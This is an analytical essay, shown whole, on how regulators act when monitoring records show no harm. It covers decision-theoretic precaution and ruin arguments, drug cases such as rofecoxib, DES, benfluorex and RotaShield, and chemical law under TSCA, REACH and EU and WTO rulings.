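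This makes caution compatible with maximising expected value. A regulator may decline an option that looks good on the listed possibilities because the catch-all makes it look bad overall. Leaving the hypothetical product alone is better by 0.2 on the listed possibilities. If those have a combined probability of 99% and the catch-all has 1%, restricting the product becomes the better choice once its average advantage in the catch-all exceeds about 20, a fifth of the loss from the suspected injury. Unlisted benefits of the product reduce that average advantage, which may not be positive.

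The averages could come from comparable past products. Suppose that one in 50 later caused an unlisted harm, and that restricting it would have saved 50 on average. If the others had no unexpected effects, the catch-all contributes 0.02 × 50 = 1, which outweighs the 0.2 advantage of leaving the product alone. After three years in which monitoring detects nothing, the probability of the suspected injury falls to 0.05% and that advantage grows to 1.95, so a contribution of 1 no longer justifies a restriction. This assumes the three years revealed nothing about unlisted harms, which is probably right if the system records only injuries that doctors know to look for.

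Grant and Quiggin are more sceptical. They argue that reasoning from past surprises does not yield well-defined probabilities, so they propose rules of thumb. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø interpret the value of a catch-all as measuring how much someone likes being surprised. Steele and Stefánsson reply that evaluating a catch-all rests on the same kind of evidence as any other evaluation. Their reply seems right where a regulator has a record of many similar products. For something as unprecedented as geoengineering, almost any number would be a guess, and it would be better to report which numbers would change the decision.

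They also defend a consistency rule. If a decision maker expects to become more aware but not to change in any other way, their current probability should equal the average of what they expect it to be later. Suppose a regulator gives unlisted harm a 1% probability but expects the figure to be 5% once it can name the missing harms. It should already be using 5%. Like the earlier check on reports and silence, this rule prevents a regulator from treating unknown harms as negligible while expecting to be alarmed by them later.

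The rule does not determine what the regulator should believe once the new possibility has been identified. Steele and Stefánsson argue that there is no general formula for this, because learning of a new possibility can change the relative probabilities of the old ones.

### Whether precaution contradicts itself

The philosopher Martin Peterson, who treats precaution as a rule about belief, argued in 2006 that it is incoherent as a rule about action. Stewart (2025) restates Peterson's two impossibility results in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* and proves them from weaker assumptions.

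One rule compares options by their chance of catastrophe. It rejects the option more likely to end in catastrophe and treats options with equal chances as equally acceptable. Suppose option A has a 0.9% chance of killing a thousand people and a 0.1% chance of killing a million, while option B has those chances reversed. Both have a 1% chance of catastrophe, so the rule treats them as equally acceptable. But making a worse outcome less likely surely improves an option, so A must be better, which contradicts the rule.

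A defender of precaution can avoid the objection by rejecting the claim that equal chances of catastrophe make options equally acceptable, and Stewart concedes that some would. Few people who worry about catastrophes think all catastrophes are equally bad.

The second result, which is harder to avoid, concerns a weaker rule under which the regulator must reject an option that is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to cause a catastrophe. The rule applies only when the two catastrophes are comparable and neither probability is negligible. It conflicts with the idea that a large enough benefit can sometimes justify a higher risk. A patient may reasonably choose an operation with a 2% risk of death over one with a 1% risk because it offers a much better chance of walking again. If a doubled risk counts as "sufficiently more likely", the rule forbids that choice.

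Peterson's critics replied that his assumptions exclude the cases where precaution matters most. Thomas Boyer-Kassem pointed to deep uncertainty, where people cannot say which of two events is more likely, and to incommensurable outcomes, which they cannot rank. Daniel Steel objected that nobody can state exactly how much extra benefit offsets a given increase in the chance of catastrophe.

Stewart answers these objections with proofs that assume less. They allow for events that can't be ranked by likelihood and outcomes that can't be ranked by value. They require only that the decision maker can say which options in any set are acceptable. The second proof also doesn't require an exact offset, only one pair of options in which it is acceptable to choose the one with the sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe.

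The second contradiction needs so few assumptions that it follows almost by definition, since one principle forbids every choice of a certain kind and the other allows at least one. Defenders must still either say that no benefit ever justifies such an increase in risk, or accept trade-offs and argue about how favourable the terms must be. The second position seems much more plausible, and both minimax regret and the residual-state condition are consistent with it.

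Stewart suggests a way to combine trade-offs with caution. The decision maker first keeps every option with the highest expected value under at least one credible probability, then chooses among those by maximin. If the hypothetical product's probability of harm is between 0 and 3.6%, waiting is best at the bottom of the range and restricting is best at the top, so the regulator keeps both options. The worst expected losses are 3.6 for waiting and 2 for restricting, so the regulator restricts. Minimax regret gives the opposite result for the same range, so a regulator who doesn't name a probability must instead defend the choice of rule. Paul Bartha and co-authors reverse Stewart's order, first avoiding catastrophe and then weighing benefits.

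### Tiny chances of ruin

An extreme enough outcome can dominate a decision even when it is almost certainly imaginary. If a critic suggests the hypothetical product might somehow end civilisation, and the regulator counts that as a loss of a billion, the action threshold falls to two in a billion. No monitoring could show the probability is below that threshold. The maker could reply that the restriction might also end civilisation, and the decision would then depend on which of two invented numbers was larger.

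Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic is one response. Another is to ignore any probability below a fixed cut-off, but small risks can add up. If a regulator approves 1,000 technologies and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a global disaster, the total risk is about one in a thousand. With a cut-off of one in 100,000, the regulator would ignore the risk from every one of them. Regulators should therefore apply any cut-off to the whole policy of approving such technologies, which is harder than assessing one application at a time.

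Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues argued in 2014 that the risk of ruin should override ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They reserved precaution for harms that could spread through a whole system and never be undone, and left local harms to normal risk management. A key part of their argument is that repeated exposure turns a small risk into a near certainty. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk*, an essay on Read's website, compares this to jumping from the second storey of a building, which someone may survive once but not repeatedly.

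The arithmetic is correct if the risk stays the same. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin at each exposure, the chance of surviving 1,000 exposures is 37%, and the chance of surviving 5,000 is under 1%. An analysis that counts only the next exposure leaves out this cumulative risk. An expected-value calculation can include it, but only if the analyst counts later exposures and everything that ruin would destroy.

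Ruin is not certain if people learn to reduce the risk. If the chance of ruin starts at one in a thousand and halves each time they repeat the activity, the total chance never exceeds one in 500. Refusing a technology can also leave people exposed to ruin from another source, such as a pandemic the technology would have helped to stop. The regulator then has to compare two chances of ruin, and a rule that forbids any such chance cannot determine which to accept.

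None of this gives the regulator a reason to restrict the hypothetical product. An injury to one user does not spread to anyone else, and the regulator can stop sales at any time. The ruin argument is much stronger against releasing an organism that reproduces and spreads, because the regulator could not recall it after discovering that monitoring had missed a harm.

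## How drug regulators act on harms that trials and reports miss

Nearly every new medicine goes on sale before anyone could have detected its rarer harms, so drug regulators have long experience of acting when the records show no harm. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 4% of new drugs eventually leave the market because of serious harms that pre-approval trials missed.

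### What approval trials miss

Approval trials are often too small to catch rare injuries and too short to catch delayed ones. Harmful interactions between drugs are even harder to detect. Suppose 3,000 people take a drug in a trial, 2% of them also take a second drug, and the combination injures 1 person in 100. Only 60 people take both, so there is a 55% chance that none is injured. If the drug later has a million users with the same habits, 20,000 will take both and 200 will be injured. Many trials also exclude people who take other medicines, so nobody in them is exposed to the combination.

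Hammad and colleagues describe drug interactions as one kind of effect modification, in which a drug's effect differs between groups. Some medicines speed up the breakdown of the hormones in contraceptives, so a woman who takes both may lose her protection against pregnancy. A trial's average result can hide such a difference. Random assignment does not fully protect a trial from bias, because the groups stop being comparable if people drop out of one for different reasons than the other.

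Trials can also miss a moderate increase in a common illness. A drug might double a 1-in-500 annual risk of heart attack. If 1,500 people took it for a year and 1,500 took a placebo, the expected number of heart attacks would be six in the drug group and three in the placebo group, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

### Screening reports for an unusual share

Once a drug is on sale, regulators search spontaneous reports for harms. They don't know how many people took each drug, so they compare shares of reports instead of rates of injury. Suppose the hypothetical product's injury also has other causes, and a regulator's database contains these reports:

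| | The suspected injury | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical product | 12 | 188 | 200 |
| All other products | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The injury accounts for 6% of the reports about the product and 1% of the reports about other products, so the proportional reporting ratio is 6. The product would easily trigger an alert under a common rule of thumb, which requires a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a statistical test that suggests chance is an unlikely explanation.

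Ratios based on few reports are unstable. If the product had only ten reports and one described the injury, the ratio would be 10. Many regulators therefore use a Bayesian method that pulls ratios based on small numbers towards 1. They then look at the lower end of the plausible range, known as EB05, and often treat a value of 2 or more as an alert.

An alert is a reason to investigate but does not establish harm. The ratio can change even if the risk to users stays the same, and a large enough fall removes the alert. This would happen if the product also caused a harmless rash that led to 1,000 more reports, because the injury's share of the product's reports would fall to 1% and the ratio to 1. It would also happen if a lawsuit against a rival drug brought in 3,000 reports of the same injury, because the share for other products would rise to 3.9% and the ratio would fall to 1.5.

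Screening works best for injuries, such as severe allergic reactions, that are rare without the drug, appear soon after a dose and are unusual enough for a doctor to suspect a medicine. If doctors do not suspect the drug, the table's count of reports naming both the drug and the injury stays near zero, and no formula applied to the table can recover the missing cases.

### Rofecoxib and heart attacks

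Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, won American approval on 20 May 1999. More than 80 million people had taken it by September 2004, when Merck withdrew it because it caused heart attacks and strokes.

Many users had arthritis and were at an age when heart attacks are common, and some rheumatic diseases raise the risk further. According to *The Tell-Tale Heart*, a study of hospital patients, a doctor at the time was very unlikely to connect a heart attack with the drug and report it.

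In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) reconstructed what the World Health Organization's database of spontaneous reports would have shown. The first report of a heart attack suspected to be caused by rofecoxib arrived in the last quarter of 2003, more than four years after approval. EB05 did not pass 2 until the last quarter of 2004, after the drug had been withdrawn, and it reached 48 by 2006. Of the eventual 2,422 reports, 93% concerned heart attacks that had happened before the withdrawal. Publicity, and perhaps lawyers, had prompted people to report them.

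The record may not have been so empty. Patadia and colleagues list "acute myocardial infarction" among their search terms but not plain "myocardial infarction", so they could have missed some early reports. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* mentions that the FDA prepared two reviews of possible cardiovascular reactions to the drug in February 2001.

By 2000, the VIGOR trial had found more heart attacks in patients taking rofecoxib than in those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Among its 8,076 patients, the heart attack rate was 0.5% with rofecoxib and 0.1% with naproxen. The trial had no placebo group, and *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* recounts that the investigators suggested naproxen protected the heart. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. The FDA added a warning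 to rofecoxib's label in April 2002. In September 2004, another trial, APPROVe, found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes with rofecoxib as with a placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug that month.

Doctors were unlikely to report these heart attacks, so the shortage of reports should have done little to reassure anyone who had read the VIGOR results. The eventual toll is uncertain. Moslemzadeh and colleagues multiply APPROVe's 16 extra heart attacks and strokes per 1,000 patients by 80 million users to get a potential 1.3 million extra cases. That is probably too high, because APPROVe's patients took the drug every day for up to three years and many ordinary users took it only briefly.

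### Diethylstilbestrol and cancer in the next generation

Doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant American women from 1940 to 1971 to prevent miscarriage. The National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer* estimates that 5 to 10 million Americans were exposed, including mothers and children. The daughters' risk of clear cell adenocarcinoma, a cancer of the vagina or cervix, was about 1 in 1,000, or about 40 times the usual risk.

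To report such a case, a doctor treating a young woman for cancer would have had to suspect a drug that her mother took before she was born. The cancer came to light because it was so unusual in young women. Massachusetts General Hospital had no record of vaginal cancer in a woman under 50 before 1966, but between 1966 and 1969 doctors in Boston treated seven patients aged 15 to 22. The gynaecologist Arthur Herbst talked to the patients and their mothers, and learned that the mothers had taken DES.

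Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer's *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* (1971) tested the link with those seven patients and one from another hospital. For each patient, the team found four women without the cancer who had been born at the same hospital within five days of her, and interviewed all the mothers. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, and none of the other 32 had. If DES were unrelated to the cancer, the chance that all seven exposed women would be among the patients would be about 1 in 2.3 million.

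Following women who had taken DES would have been much less efficient than starting from patients with the cancer and working back to the drug. The Boston team also looked at 675 women treated with DES at another hospital. These women would have had about 340 daughters, so at a risk of 1 in 1,000 the expected number of cancers was 0.3. Working back from patients is usually the better approach when a harm is very rare and the drug causes most cases of it.

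The FDA told doctors in 1971 not to prescribe DES in pregnancy, but European doctors continued prescribing it until 1978. The rare cancer had drawn attention to much more common injuries. According to the National Cancer Institute, 33% of exposed daughters had experienced infertility by age 45, compared with 15% of unexposed women. That is 180 extra cases of infertility per 1,000 exposed daughters, compared with one case of the cancer. But infertility has so many causes that no doctor would have thought a cluster of cases unusual.

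A regulator could have stopped the use of DES in pregnancy much earlier, even without evidence of harm, because a randomised trial had found by 1953 that it did not prevent miscarriage. *Like mother, like daughter, like granddaughter…* describes how doctors overlooked this result. When a drug has no benefit, patients lose almost nothing if it is restricted, so even a very small chance of harm is enough to justify restricting it. Before 1962, however, American law did not require companies to prove that new drugs worked.

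### Benfluorex and damaged heart valves

The French company Servier launched benfluorex in 1976 under the name Mediator, as a treatment for overweight people with diabetes. Doctors also prescribed it to suppress appetite. About 300,000 people a year took it in France, the same number as use the hypothetical product.

Benfluorex is a chemical relative of fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine, two appetite suppressants that left the market in 1997 because they damaged heart valves and the arteries of the lungs. Regulators therefore had the kind of prior evidence assumed for the hypothetical product. *Drug-Induced- or Rheumatic- Valvular Heart Disease in Patients Exposed to Benfluorex?* reports that benfluorex was withdrawn in Italy in 2004 and in Spain in 2005. However, it stayed on sale in France.

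According to the French drug agency, nobody reported a confirmed case of valve damage from benfluorex until 2006 (Fox News, 2014). Many doctors thought of benfluorex as a diabetes medicine and had no reason to connect it with a leaking valve. Early damage could also go unreported because it caused no symptoms. *Echocardiographic Evidence for Valvular Toxicity of Benfluorex* describes a randomised trial in which ultrasound scans found new or worse leaks, all without symptoms, in 82 patients on benfluorex and 33 on a comparison drug.

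Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, had seen patients who had taken benfluorex and had disease like that caused by fenfluramine. She and her colleagues searched their hospital's records for 2003 to 2009 and found 682 patients with a leaking mitral valve, including 27 whose leak had no known cause (Frachon, Etienne and colleagues, 2010, *Benfluorex and Unexplained Valvular Heart Disease*). Nineteen of the 27 had taken benfluorex, compared with 3 of 54 similar patients whose leaks had a known cause. After adjustment for weight, diabetes and use of dexfenfluramine, the odds of having taken benfluorex were 17 times as high in the unexplained cases (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 83). France withdrew the drug in November 2009.

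The study needed only one hospital's files and some telephone calls, so the evidence was available years before anyone looked for it. *Diabetes drug may have killed 500 in France* (Parry, 2010) gives the drug agency's estimate of about 500 deaths since 1976. If doctors had reported 6% of them, the agency would have received about 30 reports of deaths alone. Either the detection probability was far below 6% or the estimate is too high. *Benfluorex and Mortality* favours the second explanation. It accepts that the drug causes mild valve leaks but argues that there are no data for calculating a risk of death.

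Prescrire's *France's Mediator° trial* reports that the courts convicted both Servier and the drug agency over the failure. An appeal court later ordered the company to pay more than €430 million for fraud and other offences, according to Reuters' *French drugmaker Servier ordered to pay $471 million for Mediator scandal*. Servier says that by 31 July 2026 it had offered 4,549 patients a total of €293.4 million.

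### Searching health records

In active surveillance, the regulator searches medical or insurance records for harms instead of waiting for reports. A heart attack enters a patient's records whether or not the doctor suspects a drug. Several teams have therefore searched old records to see how soon this method could have detected the harm from rofecoxib. Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British general practice records and cite a 2025 analysis of Danish registers by Abbasi and colleagues.

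| Records | Comparison | First signal |
|---|---|---|
| Seven databases in four European countries | Users with non-users | Third quarter of 2000 |
| British general practice | Each patient's drug use just before the event with the same patient's earlier use | 2 years after launch |
| British general practice | Current use with past use, in patients and matched controls | 3 years after launch |
| Danish registers | Patients' own earlier use, with controls to correct for prescribing trends | 1.5 years after launch |
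| Danish registers | Groups of people followed over time | 3.5 years after launch |

All five signals came before the withdrawal, but these are favourable tests because the researchers already knew which drug and which injury to examine. Patadia and colleagues, who ran the search in the top row, did not correct for differences between users and non-users, and they estimate that delays in getting data would have held up the signal by six months to a year. Rising prescribing can bias the two-year British result, because patients are then more likely to be taking a drug now than a year ago even if it is harmless. This inflates the estimate most just after launch, when an early warning would be most useful. The Danish team's correction for prescribing trends makes this less of a concern.

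A regulator searching for unknown harms also has to examine many drugs and injuries at once. Suppose it tests 1,000 drug-injury pairs, of which ten are real harms, with a method that catches 80% of real harms and wrongly flags 5% of harmless pairs. It will get 8 true alerts and about 50 false ones.

The best-known system is Sentinel, which the FDA created in 2008. It analyses insurance and pharmacy data, and by 2016 it held records on 178 million people. Dabigatran, a blood thinner approved in 2010, soon attracted many reports of serious bleeding. Southworth, Reichman and Unger (2013), in *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding*, used a pilot version of Sentinel and found that bleeding was 1.8 to 2.6 times as common among new users of warfarin, the older alternative, as among new users of dabigatran. Dabigatran had probably attracted so many reports because doctors were paying closer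 attention to a new drug.

That analysis did not adjust for differences between the two groups of patients, but a later FDA study of older Americans did (Graham and colleagues, 2015). It found that dabigatran caused about a third as much bleeding in the brain as warfarin but 28% more in the stomach and intestines. The first analysis had correctly shown that the alarm was exaggerated, but it missed the higher risk of stomach and intestinal bleeding.

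Record searches would help least with a harm like that of DES. Americans often change insurers, so an insurer's records on a family end long before a child grows up. Cancer registries cover whole generations, but they usually don't record what drugs a patient's mother took. White, Weir and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women*, therefore had to treat every woman born from 1947 to 1971 as possibly exposed. If 3% of a generation were exposed and their risk was 40 times as high, the risk for the whole generation would be only about 2.2 times as high. If exposure doubled the risk, the overall increase would be 3%, which nobody would notice. Symptomless heart valve leaks would be missing from both kinds of records, because patients who feel well seldom have heart scans.

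### What evidence each measure requires

Regulators have a range of measures between doing nothing and banning a drug. The table gives the legal tests from European Union or United States law, whichever is clearer.

| Measure | What happens | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Extra-monitoring label (EU) | A black triangle in the product information marks a drug whose suspected reactions are especially important to report | No evidence of harm; the label is automatic for new active substances |
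| Risk management plan (EU) | The company lists known risks, potential risks and missing information, with plans for each | No evidence of harm; new applications must include a plan |
| Conditional approval (EU) | The drug goes on sale under a renewable one-year licence while the company completes its studies | Benefits outweigh risks on current data, and the gain from immediate access outweighs the risk from missing data |
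| Required follow-up study (US) | The company must investigate a serious risk | A known risk, a signal, or data suggesting a potential risk; reports and Sentinel must also be insufficient to answer the question |
| Warning on the label (US) | Doctors learn of a significant hazard | "Reasonable evidence of a causal association", without proof |
| Restricted use (US) | Only certain doctors may prescribe the drug, for example, or patients must have regular tests | The restriction is necessary for the benefits to outweigh the risks |
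| Suspension or withdrawal (EU) | Sales stop | The drug is harmful or ineffective, or its risks outweigh its benefits |

Regulators can take the least disruptive measures without evidence of a particular harm, but they need to judge the drug as a whole before taking the most disruptive ones. This roughly matches the action threshold. The "missing information" heading in a risk management plan formally records that a record showing no harm has a known gap, for example because the trials excluded pregnant women.

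The black triangle is less useful for harms that doctors would not link to a drug, since it only encourages them to report what they already suspect. A follow-up study can look for such harms, but researchers have to choose the right outcome and wait long enough to observe it. Regulators could have dealt with DES more easily under today's rules, which let them withdraw a drug simply because it doesn't work.

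Restricting a medicine can prevent much of the harm that a ban would prevent. Le Courrier de France's *Produit de santé défectueux* (2026) reports that 95 women in France had surgery in 2017 for a brain tumour linked to a common medicine. New rules followed, but the medicine stayed on the market, and by 2021 the number had fallen to seven. The article does not establish how much of the fall was due to the rules.

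Courts apply their own standards. In a Mediator case, France's highest civil court held that a seriously documented suspicion was enough to oblige the company to inform patients and doctors, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. Some American courts have required much more from people seeking compensation. Hammad and colleagues describe a 2001 review of 31 toxicity cases that examined whether claimants had to show that a product at least doubled the risk. The reasoning is that if the risk exactly doubles, half of the cases among users would have happened anyway, so only a larger increase makes the product the more likely cause of any one case.

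That test would be a poor guide to regulation. Moslemzadeh and colleagues' higher estimate for rofecoxib is a relative risk of 1.83, which implies that the drug caused about 45% of the heart attacks, strokes and heart failure among people taking it. No patient could show from that figure alone that the drug probably caused their own case, even though the total harm would be very large.

### The cost of stopping a vaccine

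Caution about medicines can also cause deaths. In August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. By July 1999 the American reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception, a bowel obstruction, in vaccinated infants. The government recommended a pause, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. Later studies put the risk at about 1 in 10,000 infants, the same as the suspected risk from the hypothetical product. Spontaneous reporting detected the harm quickly because the injury was rare and distinctive and soon followed the dose.

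Withdrawal was defensible in the United States, where rotavirus sent many children to hospital but killed only a few dozen a year. The balance was different elsewhere. *Global Illness and Deaths Caused by Rotavirus Disease in Children* (Parashar et al., 2003) estimated that the virus killed 440,000 children a year, or about 34 in every 10,000 born. A vaccine that prevented half those deaths would have saved about 17 children for each case of intussusception it caused. Vaccination would have been much safer even if every such case had been fatal.

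After the United States abandoned RotaShield, poor countries were reluctant to use it, and its maker stopped producing it. The first replacement, Rotarix, did not go on sale until January 2005, in Mexico, and the second, RotaTeq, followed in 2006. Each replacement's maker ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants to check for intussusception. Nobody knows how many children would have received RotaShield in the meantime, since price and supply would have limited its use. But the figures above imply about 1,700 avoidable deaths for every million children who missed it.

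Even those large trials could not rule out a smaller risk. In *Intussusception Risk after Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants*, Yih and colleagues (2014) used Sentinel's vaccine programme to study RotaTeq and found about 1.5 extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants after the first dose. RotaTeq's trial had vaccinated about 35,000 infants, among whom that risk would cause, on average, about half an extra case. This time the FDA added the finding to the label and left the vaccine on sale.

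## How environmental and chemicals law treats missing evidence

Industrial chemicals have nothing like the trials and reporting systems that drug regulators rely on. If a solvent or a carpet coating contributes to a cancer 30 years later, the patient's doctor will probably not suspect it, so a harmful chemical can easily have no recorded harms. Until 2016, the United States and the European Union had nearly opposite rules on who had to find out whether a chemical with no recorded harms was safe.

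### The American law of 1976

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) allows the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict chemicals that pose an "unreasonable risk". When EPA began its reviews in 1979, about 62,000 chemicals were already in use, and they stayed on sale. Before EPA could order a company to test a chemical, the old version of the U.S. Code's *Testing of chemical substances and mixtures* required it to find that the existing data were insufficient, that testing was necessary, and that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk". EPA would struggle to make that last finding without the data it wanted from the test.

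EPA needed no evidence of danger, and so could avoid this circle, if companies made a chemical in substantial quantities and exposure to it might be substantial. Even so, *Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson, 2009), testimony for Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports testing rules for only about 200 chemicals in more than 30 years. Each rule took 2 to 10 years to complete. The slow procedure seems to have limited testing at least as much as the burden of proof did.

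Companies had to notify EPA before making a new chemical, but they only had to submit test data they already had. About 700 new chemicals entered the market each year, and 85% of the notices contained no health or safety data. When data were missing, EPA compared the chemical with others of similar structure, which gives a reasonable prior probability of harm but is likely to miss a new kind of harm. Companies also had to tell EPA about any evidence of a substantial risk, so a company that ran no tests saved money and had less to report.

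Restricting a chemical under the Toxic Substances Control Act was harder still. EPA spent ten years on a rule phasing out most uses of asbestos, a known carcinogen, and in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of it for lack of "substantial evidence". If EPA couldn't meet that standard for asbestos, it had little hope of meeting it for a chemical whose harm nobody could detect. By 2009 it had restricted only five existing chemicals under the act.

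### No data, no market

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH, requires companies to produce data on chemicals. Article 5, *No data, no market*, prohibits making or selling a substance in the EU until it has been registered, if registration is required. The requirement generally starts at one tonne of a substance a year per company and covers old chemicals as well as new ones. The EU phased it in over 11 years.

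Suppose 50 of 1,000 untested chemicals are harmful. Existing evidence raises suspicion about 30 of the 1,000, of which 10 are harmful. A regulator that can order tests only where it has such evidence will find those 10, if the tests are accurate, and miss the other 40. Testing the remaining 970 chemicals would find those 40 too, but it would take about 24 sets of tests for each one found. At $300,000 per set, that is about $7 million per harmful chemical, which is cheap for identifying a widely used carcinogen but perhaps not for a chemical that few people encounter.

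REACH requires more data for substances made in larger quantities. For a substance made in quantities of 1 to 10 tonnes a year, the standard requirements include skin irritation and a test for mutations in bacteria, but no study of repeated exposure. A chemical can therefore be registered without data on cancer or on harm to unborn children. Registration shows that a company has supplied the required data, but those data may be unable to reveal a particular harm.

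REACH reverses the burden of proof only at some stages. According to GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2007), a company that wants to keep using a listed chemical "of very high concern" must generally show that it can control the risks, or that the benefits outweigh them and no suitable alternative exists. But authorities must show that any other chemical poses an unacceptable risk before they can restrict it.

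Many companies have registered with incomplete data. In 2017 the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) found important information missing from about two-thirds of the high-volume files it checked in detail. It had picked files it suspected of having gaps, so the overall share was probably lower. In a broader review published in 2018, the German government judged that about a third of high-volume files clearly fell short. The EU has since raised the minimum share of files that ECHA must check from 5% to 20%. A company with a poor file can keep selling while the agency asks for more data, so the strictness of "no data, no market" depends on those checks.

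### The American reform of 2016

Congress rewrote TSCA in 2016, partly because of long-standing concerns that EPA could not obtain enough information, according to Yen and Bowers (2018) of the Congressional Research Service. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* names the asbestos ruling as another cause. The reform changed four things:

- EPA can now require tests by issuing an order, without first making a rule or finding a risk. Under the current U.S. Code, it is enough that EPA needs the information to review a new chemical or evaluate an existing one.
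- EPA must evaluate existing chemicals to enforceable deadlines.
- It must decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering costs, and it no longer has to choose the least burdensome restriction.
- A company cannot start making a new chemical until EPA has reached a decision on it. Previously, it could go ahead if EPA did nothing for 90 days.

The reform removed the circularity in the testing rules, but the United States still has no equivalent of Article 5. Companies need not supply a minimum set of data with a new chemical, and an old chemical can stay on sale for decades before it is evaluated. EPA also needs enough staff to write the test orders and review the results. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes that GAO put EPA's handling of chemical risks on its list of high-risk programmes in 2009 and still found EPA short of capacity after the reform.

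### Where the two laws stand in late 2026

American courts have recently made it harder for EPA to act on incomplete evidence under TSCA. On 15 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit threw out EPA's 2024 restrictions on methylene chloride, a solvent, along with the finding of unreasonable risk behind them. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the court found EPA's risk assessment unsupported by substantial evidence and inconsistent with the best available science. Methylene chloride fumes have killed dozens of American workers, so the solvent's danger is already visible.

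In May 2026 a different court, the Ninth Circuit, had told EPA to reconsider its rule on the flame retardant decaBDE because the rule did not adequately address exposure through rubbish, wastewater and sewage sludge (Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend*). EPA therefore has to consider more routes of exposure and support its conclusions with stronger evidence, and doing both takes longer.

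Congress has not changed the 2016 law. A House draft from January would revise many parts of it, including the testing powers, while a Senate draft focuses on new chemicals. Bergeson (2026) explains in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* that Congress postponed both drafts as the midterm elections approached and extended EPA's power to collect fees from companies only until 11 December 2026. Aidala (2026) describes in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* how the Democrats then won both chambers. That probably makes the House draft less likely to pass, since the parties clashed over it in January.

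REACH also remains in force largely unchanged. In April 2026 the European Parliament's environment committee heard that the Commission would not propose a comprehensive revision, so plans such as registering polymers appear to have been dropped (Lorusso 2026, *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*). The Commission can still amend the technical annexes.

One proposal for the annexes addresses harm that tests of single substances cannot detect. If ten chemicals damage the liver in the same way and a person takes in each at 20% of its safe limit, the total is twice the safe amount, even though every company's file shows that its own product is safe. The European Commission's *Researchers call for greater consideration of chemical mixtures* (2026) describes a call for regulators to divide an acceptable total among the substances. EU law does not require this.

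### Legal limits on precaution

European officials cannot restrict a product merely because data are missing. The Commission's guidance of 2000 presupposes that somebody has identified a possible harmful effect and that scientists have evaluated it as fully as they can. If the risk is still uncertain, officials may take a measure that meets six conditions:

- It is proportionate to the chosen level of protection and does not aim at zero risk.
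- It does not discriminate between comparable cases.
- It is consistent with earlier measures in similar areas.
- It rests on an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting.
- Officials review it as new data arrive.
- It makes clear who must produce the missing evidence.

The guidance is not legally binding. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* collects criticisms of the guidance, including that it never sets the minimum evidence needed to act and ignores the risks a measure may create. Critics also say it assumes officials can easily reverse their decisions, although a product's reputation may not recover even if they do.

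The EU's courts partly filled the first gap in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). In 1998 the EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. Nobody had proved that this was harming patients, and the EU's own scientific committee saw no immediate risk to public health.

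The court said that officials may not rely on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning conjecture that nobody has scientifically verified, but need not wait until the harm occurs. The risk must have adequate support in the scientific data available at the time. The court upheld the ban because laboratory and field studies made the transfer of resistance plausible, and because officials may depart from a scientific committee's advice if they give scientific reasons of comparable quality.

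World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on food safety and on animal and plant health set a similar test. Under Article 5.7 of the relevant agreement, a country may provisionally restrict imports when the scientific evidence is insufficient, but it must base the restriction on "available pertinent information". It must then look for the missing evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. These rules do not cover most industrial chemicals, but they show how a trade tribunal distinguishes missing evidence from evidence that suggests safety.

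In 2003 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against Japan's restrictions on American apples, which were meant to keep out fire blight, a plant disease. Years of research and trade suggested that mature, healthy-looking apples do not spread it. The Appellate Body held that Article 5.7 applies when there is too little evidence to assess a risk, and that remaining uncertainty is not enough. In the terms used earlier, the record was silent and surveillance sensitivity was high, so Japan could not treat the risk as unstudied.

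### What these limits do with a harm that monitoring cannot detect

None of these limits requires the evidence to come from monitoring. Animal experiments, a known mechanism or injuries from a related product could all count. The hypothetical product would probably pass the *Pfizer* test even if its monitoring were structurally unable to detect the injury, because its 10% prior is based on a related product that caused the same injury. Neither court gives a minimum probability, so a regulator would still need something like the action threshold to decide whether a restriction is proportionate.

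A harm that nobody can name would fail the court's test. The residual state from the earlier section on unlisted harms counts as conjecture in the court's sense, even though it is sensible to expect surprises. This seems the right rule for bans, because otherwise officials could ban any product they disliked. But it would work poorly for testing, because a regulator may need the tests to identify the harm, which was the circular problem with the 1976 law. REACH avoids this by requiring the same basic data from every company, whether or not anyone suspects harm.

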